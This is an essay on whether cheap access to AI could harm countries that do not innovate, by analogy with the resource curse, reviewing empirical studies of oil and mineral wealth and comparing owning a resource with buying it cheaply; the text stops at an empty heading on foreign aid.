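# The resource curse and cheap machine intelligence: could access to AI hurt countries that do not innovate?

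## The resource curse and its application to artificial intelligence

The resource curse is the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly, or to have worse governments, than comparable countries without them. The economic geographer Richard Auty appears to have coined the phrase in 1993, and economists have argued since about how general the pattern is and what causes it. In the 2020s several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the idea, suspecting that machine intelligence could do to a society what oil has done to some oil states. Most of them write about the countries and companies that own the AI. Less has been written about countries that own none of it. If they can buy skilled mental work very cheaply, or get it free, they may never build the skills, firms and institutions that made other countries rich.

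Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong reached Western living standards with very few natural resources to export, as the economist Jeffrey Frankel points out in *The Natural Resource Curse* (2012). Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America had plenty of oil or ore but did much worse.

Nigeria appears to have had a higher output per person than South Korea in 1960. Nigeria's was $1,459 in 2015 dollars, according to the World Bank series in Statistics Times' *GDP per capita of Nigeria* (2024), and South Korea's was $1,038 in 2010 dollars, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*. The different base years make the comparison rough, but Akinwumi Adesina, as head of the African Development Bank, also put Korea behind Nigeria in 1960, in remarks reported by the Nigerian outlet Nairametrics. Adesina said Korea's income per person is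 now more than $36,000. Nigeria's real output per person peaked in 2015 at $2,586, less than double the 1960 figure, according to World Bank data published by Trading Economics.

Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian calculate in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003) that Nigeria's oil brought in about $350 billion at 1995 prices over 35 years, after payments to foreign oil companies. Yet between 1970 and 2000, income per person, adjusted for local prices, fell from $1,113 to $1,084, and the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36 percent to just under 70 percent.

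One pair of countries is weak evidence. Korea lacked oil, but it also had strong economic institutions and American support, as Deric Cheng (2025) notes in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*. Some resource-rich countries have also prospered. Indonesia and Nigeria both depended on oil and once had similar incomes, but thirty years later Indonesia's was four times as high, Joseph Stiglitz wrote for Project Syndicate. *Challenges and Opportunities for Resource Rich Economies* (van der Ploeg, 2010) reports that Botswana gets forty percent of its output from diamonds and has at least ten times Nigeria's income per person. Frankel's own chart of mineral exports against growth shows only a slight downward slope, with almost as many successes as failures.

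### Rents, windfalls and rentier states

A rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. In *Is America Suffering from the "Resource Curse"?*, Krugman (2026) describes the rent on oil as its value minus the cost of producing it. If a barrel costs $15 to produce and sells for $70, the owner collects a rent of $55.

A windfall is a large gain in income that a country did not earn by becoming more productive. The usual example is an oil discovery, but a grant from another country can also be a windfall. Denmark pays Greenland a large annual grant, which keeps output per person there close to the Danish level. Van der Ploeg reports that Greenland has suffered from an overvalued exchange rate and from rent seeking (efforts to capture income instead of producing it) around a comprehensive system of state firms and price controls.

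A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, usually from abroad, rather than from taxing its people. Writers apply the label loosely. They often include Norway, for example, although oil supplies only about 30 percent of its government's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Researchers have proposed several ways in which this kind of income could do harm:

- A government with oil money has little need to tax, and people who pay little tax have less hold over their government.
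- In Dutch disease, a boom in one export raises domestic wages, prices and the exchange rate, and other export industries shrink as a result.
- When income does not depend on skill, governments have less reason to pay for schools, and ambitious people may do better by chasing rents than by starting firms.
- Oil and metal prices swing widely, because supply and demand both adjust slowly, and the swings disrupt budgets and investment.
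- An oil field or a mine is a prize, and rival groups may fight over it through corruption or civil war.

Frankel also rejects the older idea that commodity prices fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactured goods, because the data show no clear downward trend.

### How the idea reached AI

Economists worried about AI's effect on poor countries before anyone compared AI to oil. Daron Acemoglu (2020) warned that a few companies in the United States and China were steering AI toward replacing labor, while the main advantage of most developing countries was still cheap labor. The Institute for New Economic Thinking published a similar warning that, because of AI, technological progress might no longer raise living standards in countries that had hoped to grow by exporting manufactured goods. Both warnings are about lost exports and do not depend on the existence of rents.

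Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, compares AI to oil in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* (2023), a letter in the company's newsletter, *The Batch*. He describes the ruler of an oil state who hires foreign contractors to pump the oil, sells it, and spends the money on security forces. Such a ruler can stay in power while most of the population produces little of value, so the ruler has little reason to educate or protect them. Ng fears that AI could put many more people in the same position as that population if it does most work better and more cheaply than they can, and if relatively few people have access to it.

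The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that a company with a good product wants to sell it to as many people as possible. Ng replies that carmakers want this too, but they do not sell many cars to people with no earnings. The danger in this first version of the argument is concentration, and as a remedy Ng tentatively suggests making AI tools cheaper and training as many people as possible to understand them.

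The best-known version followed in 2025. Drago's first essay, *The Intelligence Curse*, built on one that Rudolf Laine had published in December 2024, and the two then expanded the argument into a series, also called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Drago defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Drago and Laine argue that AGI resembles coal or oil more than the plow or the computer, because it takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will control it, and those who get their income from it will not need other people for revenue. They expect states and firms to then stop investing in people, which they call the intelligence curse. Ng had worried mostly about who gets access to AI, but the problem Drago and Laine describe would remain even if every government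 and company could buy it, because each buyer would then have less use for its workers.

Writers on development have mostly examined AI's effects on poorer countries from angles other than the resource curse. Cheng, who directs research at the non-profit Windfall Trust, argues that AI threatens the "development ladder", the sequence from farming to simple manufacturing to more valuable goods and services. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Daniel Björkegren asks whether advanced AI will let poorer countries leapfrog human knowledge work or leave them behind.

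The economists Sundaram and Wesselbaum come closest to arguing that access to AI could hurt countries that do not innovate. They warn of an "AI-poverty trap", and Sundaram says that reliance on technology controlled by firms such as Google and OpenAI could stifle local innovation, according to Scoop's *Economists Urge Action To Prevent 'AI Poverty Traps'*. But the article is mostly about too little access: weak internet coverage, few phones, and a shortage of skilled workers. Only one sentence suggests that good, cheap access might itself do damage.

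### Owners, suppliers and buyers

The oil analogy runs together three questions, about countries in quite different positions.

Drago and Laine's argument best fits countries that own AI or are home to the companies that do. These countries collect AI rents, the profits above cost that go to the owners of models, chips, data centers and other scarce inputs. Their governments could rely more on taxing a handful of very profitable companies and less on taxing wages, much as an oil state relies on its oil company.

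Other countries supply what the AI industry needs, such as metals, electricity or land for data centers. Mineral exporters face the same resource curse as before, with the AI industry as a new buyer. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The analogy fits less well where a country supplies labor, because wages for that work are not rents. Kenya, for instance, has put resources into call centers, content moderation and data labeling.

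Other countries only buy or receive AI. They may pay a foreign company for each use, get a service through an aid program, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's continuing permission. A country can be in more than one position. Kenya, for example, labels data for AI developers and also uses their products.

The analogy fits countries that buy AI poorly, because they receive no rents. Money leaves the country or does not move at all, so there is no foreign income to free the government from taxing, push up the exchange rate or tempt rebels. If AI is like oil, a country that buys AI is like a country that imports oil. Cheap imported raw materials were not a curse for South Korea, which, as Cheng recounts, built refineries while importing all its oil, and steel mills without any iron of its own.

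Anyone who thinks countries that buy machine intelligence could be harmed therefore has to explain how it differs from oil. The most promising answer is that Korea imported materials and learned to supply the skill itself, whereas a country that imports intelligence is importing the skill.

### The argument about countries that buy AI

"Cheap intelligence" here means AI that can do much skilled mental work for a small fraction of what human experts cost.

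1. Prosperity that lasts comes from building skills, firms and institutions.
2. The need to innovate is what makes countries build them.
3. Cheap intelligence removes that need.
4. So access to cheap intelligence can leave such countries worse off in the long run.

The claim about where lasting prosperity comes from has the most support. Cheng describes how assembly-line workers in East Asia learned precision manufacturing, their supervisors learned quality control, and some of them later left to start businesses or train others. Economists call this learning by doing, which means productivity growth that comes from production experience. There are exceptions, such as the richest Gulf states, but few countries have that much oil per person.

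The claim about need is weaker. Frankel makes a version of it when he writes that governments without resources "have no choice but to develop decentralized, democratic and diversified economies". This is plausible for Korea or Singapore, but it does not hold as a general rule. Many countries without oil needed to innovate and stayed poor, while the United States innovated despite having abundant minerals. By 1913 it was the world's dominant producer of nearly every major industrial mineral, and its share of production far exceeded its share of known reserves. Van der Ploeg credits mining education, geological knowledge and a favorable legal system. In the same period, the country came to lead the world in manufacturing. Need may help, but a country can also build skills because they are profitable.

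A government that can get competent engineering designs or legal drafts from a machine has less reason to train engineers and lawyers. But it still has to pay for its imports, and cheap AI does not earn foreign currency the way an oil well does. It also needs what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, records, infrastructure and organization that let a country use outside knowledge. If using AI well takes a lot of this capacity, cheap AI gives countries a new reason to build it. If future systems need very little, the argument that AI removes the need to develop skills at home becomes stronger. A machine that can do an engineer's work can probably also help teach engineering, so access to AI could make skills cheaper to acquire while making them less necessary.

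The argument is also incomplete, because a country that builds fewer skills and firms as a result of cheap intelligence is worse off only if that loss outweighs its gains from AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's income would grow 3 percent a year without AI. With AI, income jumps 20 percent at once, but growth falls to 2 percent because the country learns less. For almost 19 years, its income is higher than it would have been without AI, and after that it is lower. If growth falls only to 2.9 percent, its income stays higher for nearly two centuries. The argument therefore depends on how much learning a country gives up, and on whether the benefits of AI arrive once or keep growing as the models improve. The models have been improving quickly, so assuming a single jump is probably too pessimistic.

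### Two meanings of "hurt"

In the conclusion, "worse off" can mean worse off than the country would have been without AI, or further behind rich countries. People easily confuse the two. The United Nations University, for example, has warned that developing nations risk being "left behind forever", which refers to the gap with rich countries.

Both can be measured in income per person, and they can give opposite results. For example, a poor country might have a tenth of the income of its rich neighbor. Without AI, the poor country would grow 3 percent a year and the rich one 2 percent. With AI, the poor country would grow 4 percent a year and the rich one 5 percent.

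| After 20 years (invented figures) | Poor country's income (100 at the start) | Rich country's income as a multiple of the poor country's |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 181 | 8.2 |
| With AI | 219 | 12.1 |

The poor country ends up 21 percent richer than it would have been, but it loses its catch-up growth. This is the growth that lets a poorer country narrow the gap with richer ones, largely by adopting existing technology. Whether losing it counts as harm depends on what one cares about. A wider gap can weaken a country's bargaining power and lead skilled people to emigrate, but its people can still afford more than they otherwise could. The conclusion of the numbered argument is stronger, that people would be able to afford less than they otherwise could.

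"Without AI" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has AI, or that other countries have it and this one does not. Acemoglu and Cheng worry about AI in rich countries taking over work that poor countries used to sell. A poor country that refused to buy AI would still suffer that loss, and probably a larger one. The numbered argument is about access, so the right comparison is with a country that goes without AI while everyone else uses it, which makes any claim of harm hard to establish.

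Comparing Nigeria with South Korea raises the same difficulty. Nigeria's income fell far behind South Korea's, but that doesn't establish that Nigeria would have been richer without its oil. Without it, Nigeria might have grown like South Korea, or stayed poor like many other countries that had no oil.

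## How strong the evidence for the resource curse is

Nobody can observe a Nigeria without oil, so economists have compared many countries instead. Most later work responds to Sachs and Warner (1995), *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner compared each country's natural resource exports in 1971, as a share of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), with its economic growth from then until 1989. Countries with a high share tended to grow more slowly, even after Sachs and Warner allowed for differences in initial income, trade policy, government efficiency and investment.

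In a revised version with the same title, Sachs and Warner (1997) moved the starting year to 1970 and plotted 95 developing countries. They counted farm products as resources, along with minerals and fuels. Resource exports averaged 16 percent of GDP. Their simplest regression of growth on resource exports, controlling for initial income, gave a coefficient of -9.43. At the same initial income, a country with resource exports at 32 percent of GDP therefore grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than one at 16 percent. Their smallest estimate of this difference was about 0.6 points. Over 20 years, growing 1.5 points a year more slowly leaves a country 26 percent poorer than it would have been, and growing 0.6 points more slowly leaves it 12 percent poorer.

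This result does not depend on oil, although people often cite it as evidence about oil. The estimate hardly changed when Sachs and Warner left out the 11 oil exporters in one of their regressions. Leite and Weidmann (1999) later split the resources into four categories and found a curse only for food exports, according to the literature review in Kinnaman (2017), *Lifting the Curse*. However, eight slow-growing oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, are missing from the sample because their data were incomplete. Sachs and Warner thought adding countries like these would probably have strengthened the result.

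### Dependence and abundance

The main objection is about the measure. Resource exports divided by GDP can be high because a country has a lot of resources, or because it has little else. Here are two invented countries with equally valuable mines:

| Per person, invented figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral exports | $200 | $200 |
| All other output | $1,800 | $300 |
| GDP | $2,000 | $500 |
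| Mineral exports as a share of GDP | 10% | 40% |

Country B looks four times as "resource rich" as Country A. Suppose its other industries failed because the government kept seizing factories. If the same government stays in power, Country B will probably grow slowly for the next 20 years too, and a regression could make the minerals look like the cause.

Sachs and Warner adjusted for initial income, but countries with the same income can still differ in how much they earn outside mining. If two countries both have incomes of $1,000 and one gets $100 from minerals while the other gets $400, the second earns only $600 outside mining, compared with $900 for the first. Whatever held back the rest of its economy may also slow the second country's later growth. According to Kinnaman, Cerny and Filer (2007) found that the curse faded once they accounted for the size of the rest of the economy.

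To address this problem, Sachs and Warner added each country's growth in the 1960s to the regression, reasoning that a country with bad policies should already have been growing slowly. The effect of resources remained. This is a sensible check, but it would miss a country whose policies got worse around 1970. In a later paper, *The curse of natural resources*, they also reported little direct evidence that geography, climate or some other unobserved obstacle to growth explained the result.

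A country can be "resource rich" because resource exports make up a large share of its economy (dependence) or because it has a lot of resources in the ground (abundance). In *The resource curse revisited and revised* (2008), Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argue that the usual measure captures dependence. In the working paper that preceded the article, they found that dependence had no effect on growth, while abundance raised growth and was associated with better institutions. They called the resource curse a red herring in the working paper, but wrote in the published article that it "may be" one.

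Their explanation is that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and keep exporting commodities. A column in The Broker, *The resource curse hype*, made the same case and compared the literature on the curse to the Pokémon craze.

The positive effect of abundance has not held up well, though. Brunnschweiler and Bulte measured abundance with World Bank estimates of the value of minerals underground. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, found that where the Bank lacked data on reserves, it had assumed that all deposits would last another 20 years, so its estimate of their value was 18.3 times the current yearly rent. A country that pumps faster therefore appears to have more oil in the ground, and the measure of abundance has much the same problem as the measure of dependence.

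Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke also found that Brunnschweiler and Bulte had accidentally used income figures that included inflation, and they objected to how the pair tried to rule out reverse causation. Brunnschweiler and Bulte had predicted each country's resource exports from its openness to trade in the 1950s and whether it had a presidential system, so that later slow growth could not have influenced the predictions. But early openness may affect growth directly, and the two variables predicted exports poorly. When van der Ploeg and Poelhekke corrected these problems and used estimates of physical reserves instead, they found neither a curse nor a blessing.

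They then looked at volatility and found an indirect curse. Countries that depended on oil and minerals had more erratic growth, and those with erratic growth tended to grow more slowly. By their estimate, dependence reduces growth on balance in any country where the standard deviation of unexpected swings in yearly growth (roughly, their typical size) is above 2.45 percentage points. Bolivia and Norway had about the same dependence on oil and minerals between 1970 and 2003, around 15 percent, but only Bolivia was above this threshold. Of the other 67 countries in the sample, 47 were also above it. The exact threshold is not very reliable, because reserves were a weak predictor of exports in this calculation.

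### Putting the studies together

Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, collected 605 estimates from 43 studies of how natural resources affect economic growth. About 40 percent found a negative effect, 40 percent found no effect and 20 percent found a positive one.

Havranek and colleagues also tested for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor certain results. If economists prefer to report a curse, the least precise studies will tend to show the largest negative effects, because an imprecise study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. After correcting for this bias and for differences in method, they found only weak overall support for the curse.

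About 60 percent of the estimates pass the usual test of significance. If resources had no effect anywhere and the methods were sound, only about 5 percent would pass, half of them negative and half positive. The findings therefore don't show that resources make no difference. Either the effect differs between countries and kinds of resources, or many of the regressions are measuring something other than the effect of resources, and probably both are true.

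The estimates are also not independent. In an earlier version of the meta-analysis, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015) used 402 estimates from 33 studies, and 52 of those estimates came from Brunnschweiler and Bulte. In that version, they also found that oil was less prone to the curse than diamonds and precious metals. Dauvin and Guerreiro's meta-analysis, *The Paradox of Plenty* (2016), covered 1,419 estimates from 69 studies and did find a "soft curse" in developing countries. An average over all countries may therefore understate the curse in poor ones.

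The results of these regressions can also appear or vanish depending on which of the dozens of plausible causes of growth a study includes. Arin and Braunfels (2018), in *The resource curse revisited*, dealt with this by using Bayesian model averaging, which averages over the possible regressions and gives more weight to those that the data make more probable. They considered 54 possible causes of growth, and including or excluding each one gives about 18 quadrillion possible regressions. Using data on 91 countries from 1970 to 2014, they found no curse. Oil rents raised long-run growth, and the result was robust.

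This is good evidence against a general oil curse, but it has limits. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that the weights are sensitive to the researcher's starting assumptions, even in large samples. Averaging also does not separate cause from effect, so if the two are mixed up in most of the regressions, they will be mixed up in the average.

The length of the period studied also matters. Arin and Braunfels later studied shorter periods with Christina Zenker, and *On the Transmission Channels for the Resource Curse* (2019) reports that oil revenues lowered growth in the medium run. The effect came through medium-term trends in oil prices, which fits van der Ploeg and Poelhekke's findings on volatility.

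Kinnaman repeated Sachs and Warner's regression with different starting years. Resource exports had a significant negative effect over the 20 years beginning in 1970. The estimate rose steadily as the starting year moved forward, and it was positive and significant for the 20 years beginning in 1994. Kinnaman concludes that whatever curse existed in 1970 has disappeared. But the later periods may just have been good times to sell commodities. The last one ended in 2014, after about a decade of mostly high prices, and Arin and Braunfels's data end in the same year.

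Studies of new discoveries avoid part of the problem with dependence, because economists can compare a country before and after a discovery. According to Kinnaman, Smith (2015) found that major discoveries since 1950 raised GDP by 40 percent in the long run, with larger gains outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. But GDP includes the oil itself, so it can rise a lot without much change in the rest of the economy.

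### The conditional curse

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, argue that whether resources help or hurt a country depends on the quality of its institutions.

In their model, entrepreneurs can either run businesses or go after resource money through political influence and corruption. Mehlum and colleagues call them producers and grabbers. They describe a country's institutions with a number, λ, which is the amount of resource income each producer gets relative to each grabber. If λ is 0, grabbers take everything. If λ is 1, grabbing has no advantage. Everyone chooses to produce as long as λ is at least

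λ* = R / (R + P)

where R is the country's total resource rent and P is the total profit its entrepreneurs would make if they all ran businesses. If the rent is 100 and the profit would be 300, λ* is 0.25. If a discovery raises the rent to 300, λ* rises to 0.5. A country with λ at 0.4 had good enough institutions before the discovery and no longer does.

Below the threshold, extra resources reduce total income in the model, which is a stronger result than some of them being wasted. Income falls because producers are also one another's customers. When some of them leave to become grabbers, the market shrinks for the rest, running a business becomes less profitable, and more producers leave. The country loses more in production than it gains in rent.

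Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on Sachs and Warner's own data, with 87 countries and growth from 1965 to 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 by averaging five ratings from the company Political Risk Services, which cover the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that a government will repudiate its contracts. Then they added an interaction term, which is resource exports multiplied by the institutional score. It lets the effect of resources change as institutions improve. The result was

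effect of resources on growth = -14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The effect changes sign at 14.34 / 15.40, or about 0.93. Fifteen of the 87 countries scored high enough, including the United States, Canada, Australia and Norway. Putting other scores into the equation gives a sense of the sizes involved:

| Institutional quality | Change in yearly growth if resource exports are 10 points higher as a share of national income |
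|---|---|
| 0.30 | -0.97 points |
| 0.50 | -0.66 points |
| 0.83 (Ireland) | -0.16 points |
| 0.93 | 0 |
| 1.00 | +0.11 points |

This study's equation implies that resources hurt growth under bad institutions more than they help it under good ones, so the common summary that resources are a blessing with good institutions and a curse with bad ones overstates the benefit. Even a country with a perfect institutional score gains only about a tenth of a percentage point, and 72 of the 87 countries score below the threshold at which the effect turns positive. The threshold also depends on how resources are measured. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, their coefficients implied a threshold of about 0.60. When they left out African countries, the interaction term got smaller and was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

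Their grouping of countries is odd in places. They took the 42 countries with resource exports above 10 percent of GDP and split them in half by institutional score. Countries with more resources tended to grow more slowly in the half with worse institutions, but the other half showed no clear relationship. The better half includes Belgium and the Netherlands, which few people would call resource economies. It also includes Venezuela, which their article cites as an example of dysfunctional institutions. Indonesia, which did far better than Nigeria, is in the worse half.

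The argument holds only if institutions came before growth, but Sachs and Warner's rule-of-law rating, which comes from the same company, dates from 1982, well into the growth period. A country that had prospered by then could have received a better rating as a result. Mehlum and colleagues cite Boschini and others (2004), who predicted institutional quality from latitude and the share of people speaking a European language, and still found the interaction between resources and institutions. When they used the death rates of early European settlers as the predictor instead, some of the results lost statistical significance, though the sample was also smaller.

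Newer data give some support to the idea that oil's effect on growth depends on institutions. In *Oil Wealth and Economic Growth Revisited* (2017), a working paper on model averaging, Arin added an interaction between oil revenues and institutional quality. The interaction had a robust positive effect on growth, and oil rents by themselves no longer did. Arin concluded that oil raises growth only where institutions are good enough.

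Resources might also change institutions, for example by helping a ruler hold on to power without elections. If so, a country that starts with bad institutions suffers what Mehlum, Moene and Torvik call a double resource curse in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006). Sachs and Warner found worse institutions in resource-rich countries, but estimated that this reduced GDP by only about 7 percent over 20 years.

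### Botswana, Norway and Guyana

Botswana and Norway are the standard examples of countries that escaped the curse because they already had good institutions. Norway was one of the poorest countries in Europe in 1900. It grew by exporting timber and fish and generating hydroelectric power, and it was a long-established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969. Botswana had the fastest growth in the world after 1965, while its diamond industry expanded. Acemoglu and others (2002) credit its institutions, and Mehlum and colleagues note that it scored best in Africa on a corruption index.

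In both cases, the events happened in the right order, which the regressions cannot establish. Botswana is an especially good case because Havranek and colleagues found diamonds to be among the resources most prone to the curse.

Botswana, however, is poorly represented in the statistics. Its diamond exports were only about 5 percent of GDP in 1970, when Sachs and Warner measured dependence. Several mines opened over the next 15 years, and a regression that starts from 1970 exports mostly misses their diamonds. Sachs and Warner suggest that Botswana simply had a 20-year boom as new mines kept adding to its output. Botswana is also not among the 42 resource-rich countries that Mehlum and colleagues plotted.

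The larger problem is that two countries can differ in many ways at once. Norway had rich neighbors to trade with, an educated population and a large shipping industry. Botswana had fewer than a million people to share its diamond revenue. Either might have done well even with somewhat worse institutions, and Bolivia might have struggled even with somewhat better ones. Kinnaman lists the usual winners and losers, Norway and Botswana among them, and concludes that exchanging such anecdotes brings nobody closer to an answer.

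Guyana may be a better test because the outcome is still unknown. It was in the worse half of Mehlum and colleagues' list, long before it had any oil. So far, oil seems to have helped its economy, whose total output more than quadrupled in the five years after offshore production began at the end of 2019.

But a resource curse would also begin with a rise like this. Sachs and Warner describe the same path as in the invented AI example earlier, where income jumps at once but slower growth afterward can eventually leave the country behind. Guyana's GDP figures mostly record the jump. It will take years to collect the more useful evidence, which is how the country's farms, factories and services do once oil production stops rising. If growth did slow, that still would not prove that Guyanese people had lost out, because resources can be good for consumption without being good for growth, as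 Sachs and Warner point out.

### Oil towns in Brazil

Comparing places within one country avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries such as Norway and Bolivia. Towns in Brazil, for example, share a currency, a legal system and a national government, but only some get money from oil.

*Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared Brazilian municipalities with different amounts of oil output. Those with more oil collected more revenue and reported spending more on public goods and services. But household surveys and administrative records showed that social transfers, infrastructure, public services and household income rose less than the reported spending would suggest, if they rose at all.

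Offshore oil is the most informative case because a town can receive the money without having much of the industry. In the 2009 version of their study, Caselli and Michaels explain that the extra revenue came mainly from royalties paid by the oil company Petrobras, and that offshore oil had no effect on the size or makeup of the rest of a town's economy. To trace the missing money, they used reports from the Brazilian media and federal police, and found that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors.

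This is probably the most convincing evidence that governments waste windfalls. It is weaker evidence for a curse, because the towns got much less out of the money than they should have but did not become poorer. The comparison also cannot show any harm that oil does to Brazil as a whole, such as Dutch disease, which would hurt manufacturers in towns with and without oil.

### What an analogy with AI can borrow

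The best-supported conclusion from this research is that a country can receive a great deal of money and benefit little from it. The evidence that easy wealth usually makes countries poorer is much weaker. The argument that AI will be a curse because oil was one therefore relies on a result that economists still dispute and that seems to depend on the country, the resource and the period.

The conditional version of the resource curse has better support, but it applies poorly to countries that buy AI, because they receive no rents for entrepreneurs to fight over. The volatility result does not apply directly either, because it is about countries whose export earnings swing with world prices.

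Sachs and Warner's preferred explanation, Dutch disease, may be more useful. As manufacturing shrinks, a country loses learning by doing, and its productivity grows more slowly even if nobody steals anything. Cheap AI could conceivably have a similar effect by replacing work from which people learn. But Sachs and Warner were least able to test this part of their argument, and they called the assumption that manufacturing has special benefits "somewhat speculative".

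The dispute over dependence and abundance could recur in research on AI. A country with few engineers will probably use AI for a large share of its engineering. If economists later find that countries that rely heavily on AI have few engineers and grow slowly, they might blame AI, even though the shortage may have come first.

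## Owning a valuable resource compared with buying it cheaply

An oil exporter earns money from abroad, while a country that buys cheap intelligence benefits from a lower price. Both can gain, but the gains go to different people, and most explanations of the resource curse depend on who gets them.

### A royalty and a price cut

This example uses four invented small countries. Country A has an oil field, and foreign companies pay its treasury $1 billion a year in royalties. The other three have no oil, but AI lowers the price of expert services such as legal drafting and engineering design from $100 an hour to $10. Country B imports 10 million hours of these services a year. Country C buys the same number of hours from its own experts, and Country D's experts sell the same number abroad.

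| Country | First effect on yearly income | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| A, owns oil | +$1 billion | The treasury gains |
| B, imports expert services | +$0.9 billion | Many buyers each gain a little |
| C, makes its own | About zero | Buyers gain $0.9 billion and experts lose $0.9 billion |
| D, exports them | Up to -$0.9 billion | Experts and their employers lose |

Country B can now buy for $100 million the services that used to cost it $1 billion. It will probably gain more than the $900 million it saves, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Suppose its buyers double their use to 20 million hours, and the extra hours are worth an average of $55 each to them. Those extra hours are worth $550 million and cost $100 million, which adds $450 million and brings the total gain to $1.35 billion.

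Country C gains nothing overall if its experts match the new price, but it can gain if they move to other work. Suppose they all find jobs that pay $60 an hour, and buyers get their legal drafts and designs from a foreign AI company for $10 per hour of expert work replaced. The buyers gain $900 million and the experts lose $400 million, so the country is $500 million better off. If the experts find no work, it is $100 million worse off. The country gains as long as the experts' new work is worth more per hour than the $10 that buyers pay the AI company.

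Country D's loss is smaller if its experts can find better work than selling their time for $10 an hour, but this helps little in a country with a large call-center industry.

Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton reach Country B's result more generally. In the simplest model of Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a small country imports AI and sells everything it makes at fixed world prices. A small change in the price of AI then changes national income by

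dY/dp = -M

where Y is national income, p is the price of AI and M is the amount of AI the country imports. If it imports 10 million units and the price falls by $1, its income rises by $10 million. Some people can still lose, because a change in the price of AI raises the wages of either skilled or unskilled workers and lowers the wages of the other group.

The ruler of Country A decides who gets the $1 billion. In Country B, the savings go to hospitals, builders and households, and a ruler who wants the money has to find and tax it. Officials and their friends could still capture some of the savings in two ways. The government may buy a lot of expert services, and a minister whose costs fall by 90 percent could keep the old budget and pocket the difference. A ruler could also restrict imports. If a friend of the president had the only license to sell AI, he could buy it for $10 an hour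 and resell it for $90, making $800 million a year on 10 million hours. Rulers have restricted imports of ordinary goods in this way. The economist Anne Krueger, who popularized the term "rent seeking" in 1974, estimated that import licenses in Turkey were worth about 15 percent of national income in 1968.

### What each explanation of the curse needs

| Feature | Oil, for a country that exports it | AI, for a country that buys it |
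|---|---|---|
| Who collects the income | Mostly the government | Nobody, but users pay less |
| How easily a ruler can seize it | Easily, because there are few wells and contracts | With difficulty, unless the ruler controls imports |
| Whether it runs out | Yes | No, though a supplier can raise the price or cut off access |
| Whether its price swings | Widely, in both directions | It mostly falls for a given level of ability |
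| How many people it employs | Few | Few, and it may replace many |
| Whether it can be used to make other things | Yes, but the exporter can just sell it | Yes, and most of its value comes from this |

A government can stop taxing its people only if it has another source of income, so this explanation depends on oil's first two features. The explanation about corruption and civil war applies only where there is something a group can seize. Rebels can hold an oil field, but they gain little by capturing a clinic that uses a chatbot.

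Dutch disease requires either foreign income that people spend at home or a booming industry that hires workers away from factories. Athey and Scott Morton call the analogy with AI incomplete, because companies that adopt AI often let workers go. Those workers compete for jobs elsewhere, which lowers wages, whereas an oil boom raises them. A mild version is still possible, because a country that saves money on AI may spend some of it on housing or restaurant meals and drive up those prices. Dutch disease is worse with oil because oil runs out and the country may need its factories again later.

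The volatility explanation applies when prices swing and a government's revenue depends on them. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price customers paid for large AI models fell 39 percent in a month. A similar fall in oil prices would severely damage an oil exporter's budget, but a fall in AI prices helps a country that buys AI.

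The last of the five explanations is that oil gives a government less reason to pay for schools, because the industry employs so few people. AI could have the same effect, even in a country that collects no rent from it, if machines do the skilled work. This explanation is the most likely of the five to apply to countries that buy AI.

The last feature in the table works against the curse, because a cheaper input makes it easier for other industries to export.

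### Countries that grew on imported oil

Japan has almost no oil of its own. In the 1960s it replaced much of its coal with cheap imported oil, and its economy grew by about 10 percent a year. South Korea later did much the same. Neither government collected oil royalties, so both had to tax their people, and both countries had to export manufactured goods to pay for the oil.

The risk for a country that imports a resource is that its price will rise. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and Japan's output fell in 1974 for the first time since its postwar recovery began. South Korea kept growing then, but its economy shrank in 1980, after a second oil shock and the assassination of President Park Chung-hee. Both countries recovered. Japanese companies closed most of their aluminum smelters, which used a lot of electricity, and Japan exported more cars and electronics.

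A country can depend completely on a foreign input and still get rich, as Japan did with oil, though many other oil importers did not. However, oil did not replace Japan's engineers.

Computers are a closer comparison because they do some mental work. *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT* (Bayoumi and Haacker, 2002), a study of many countries, found that the benefits of cheaper information technology went mainly to its users, not its producers. A country that makes computer chips has to sell them for less each year, so its customers get much of the benefit of its progress.

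The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* makes a similar argument about AI. Developing countries do not need their own AI laboratories or chip factories to benefit, but their people need reliable internet access, without which a lower price does not help them. The paper reports that only 20 percent of people in low-income countries had used the internet in the previous three months, compared with about 90 percent in high-income countries.

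### Foreign aid

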